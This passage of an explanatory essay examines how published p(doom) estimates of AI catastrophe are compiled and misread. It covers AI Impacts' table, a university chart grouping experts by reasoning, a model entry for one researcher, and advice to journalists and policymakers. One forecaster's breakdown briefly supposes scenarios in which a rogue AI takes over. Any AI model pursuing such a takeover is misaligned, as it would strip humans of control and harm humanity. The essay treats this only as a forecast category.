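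Combining experts' guesses can improve accuracy when their errors cancel out, although Shendruk thinks it only turns many baseless numbers into one. On the tournament's 38 questions, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's. But it was no better than assuming that current trends would continue, and there is no past trend in extinction to extend. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can justify these probabilities to a sceptic therefore applies to a careful survey as well as to a podcast guest's estimate.

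### Two better lists

AI Impacts' table gives the event, year and source of each estimate, and marks whether the figure is the person's latest best guess or an older or conditional one. For example, Rohin Shah gave 5% in 2020 for an existential risk from AI, and 33–70% in 2021 for human extinction if literally no one tries to address the problem. A list of the percentages alone would make him look many times more worried after a year, but the table includes the assumption and marks the higher figure as not his best guess.

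AI Impacts also reproduces some people's workings. The forecaster Peter Wildeford once divided the rest of the century into 13 scenarios, five of which count as AI catastrophes:

13% + 7% + 4% + 1% + 0.2% = 25.2%

Only the last two, which add up to 1.2%, involve human extinction. In the others, a rogue AI or a small group of people takes over, or humanity causes a catastrophe by mistreating animals or digital minds. A reader who uses "doom" to mean extinction would need the 1.2% figure, which a list showing only 25% would leave out.

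The table's main weakness is its age. It was last edited in December 2023, and even then it gave Christiano's 2019 figure as his most recent, although he had published his long breakdown in April 2023.

Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, groups people by their reasoning. The four positions are that outside controls on AI are enough, that the problem is serious but solvable with effort, that outside controls are inadequate, and that alignment is unsolvable. Readers can use these groups to judge what might change someone's mind. A new method for controlling AI should reassure someone who only doubted that engineers would find one in time, but not someone who thinks the task is impossible.

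Some people don't fit any of the groups. For example, someone may have a low p(doom) because they expect AI to stop improving, and have no opinion about controls. The compilers also have to judge which group each speaker belongs to, which is harder than copying a number. They mark leaders and co-founders of companies that build advanced AI as having a conflict of interest, but say this isn't an accusation of dishonesty. A fuller version would also mark campaigners and authors whose income depends on public concern about AI.

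### A model entry

A good entry would let readers compare a figure with others without having to find the original interview. Evan Hubinger's might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" |
| Question asked | none; he was replying to Jacob Coxon's resignation post |
| Event | AI kills all humans |
| Time horizon | ten years, to September 2036 |
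| Assumptions | none stated |
| Kind of view | personal; he doesn't say whether he adjusted it for other people's opinions |
| Venue | X |
| Date | 8 September 2026 |
| Earlier statements | October 2023, in an online discussion: p(doom) "around 80%", with no event or time horizon |

Compilers should write "none stated" when they don't know something, because others will soon copy a reasonable guess as fact. They should also take the date from the original post. *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) and Axios both date Hubinger's statement to a Tuesday, which was 8 September. Harford's website dates his column 22 October, and in it he writes that Hubinger posted "a couple of weeks ago", so a compiler who relied on the column would date the statement a month late.

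Even with better entries, the people on the list would be representative only if compilers chose whom to include before looking for numbers and kept an entry for anyone who refused to answer. They could, for example, include the heads of the ten largest AI developers. Hassabis's entry would then record his refusal, his reason for it and the word "non-zero".

### What to write from a list

Journalists can fairly quote a named person's estimate if they say what the person was estimating. They can also write that some leading AI scientists and executives put the risk at 10% or more, and that other experts think that is far too high. Claims about experts in general need a survey.

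| Claim a list can't support | Claim with better support |
|---|---|
| Experts put the odds of AI doom at 25% | The median expert in a 2026 survey gave a 2% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 |
| Experts are becoming more worried | Joseph Carlsmith raised his odds of an AI catastrophe by 2070 from 5% in 2021 to above 10% in 2022 |
| Amodei is more worried than Hubinger | Amodei gave 10–25% for a disaster on the scale of civilisation, and Hubinger gave above 10% for everyone dying within a decade |

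Even people with good data can easily compare estimates of different events. The Forecasting Research Institute began its launch post by contrasting its experts' 0.3% and 2% with a 25% chance of human extinction, which it attributed to Amodei. Neither Amodei nor the experts had estimated the chance of extinction, and the events they had estimated also differed from each other.

Policymakers should be especially careful with models that use figures from lists. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes scenarios with inputs chosen to match particular people's estimates. One, named "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", represents LeCun and produces a figure of 0.01%. The paper acknowledges that these are rough guesses, but citing the result as support for LeCun's opinion would be circular.

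A legislative committee could use a list to find witnesses who disagree, then send them all the same written question, specifying the event, the deadline and any assumptions. The answers would still be only a handful of opinions, but the committee could compare them.
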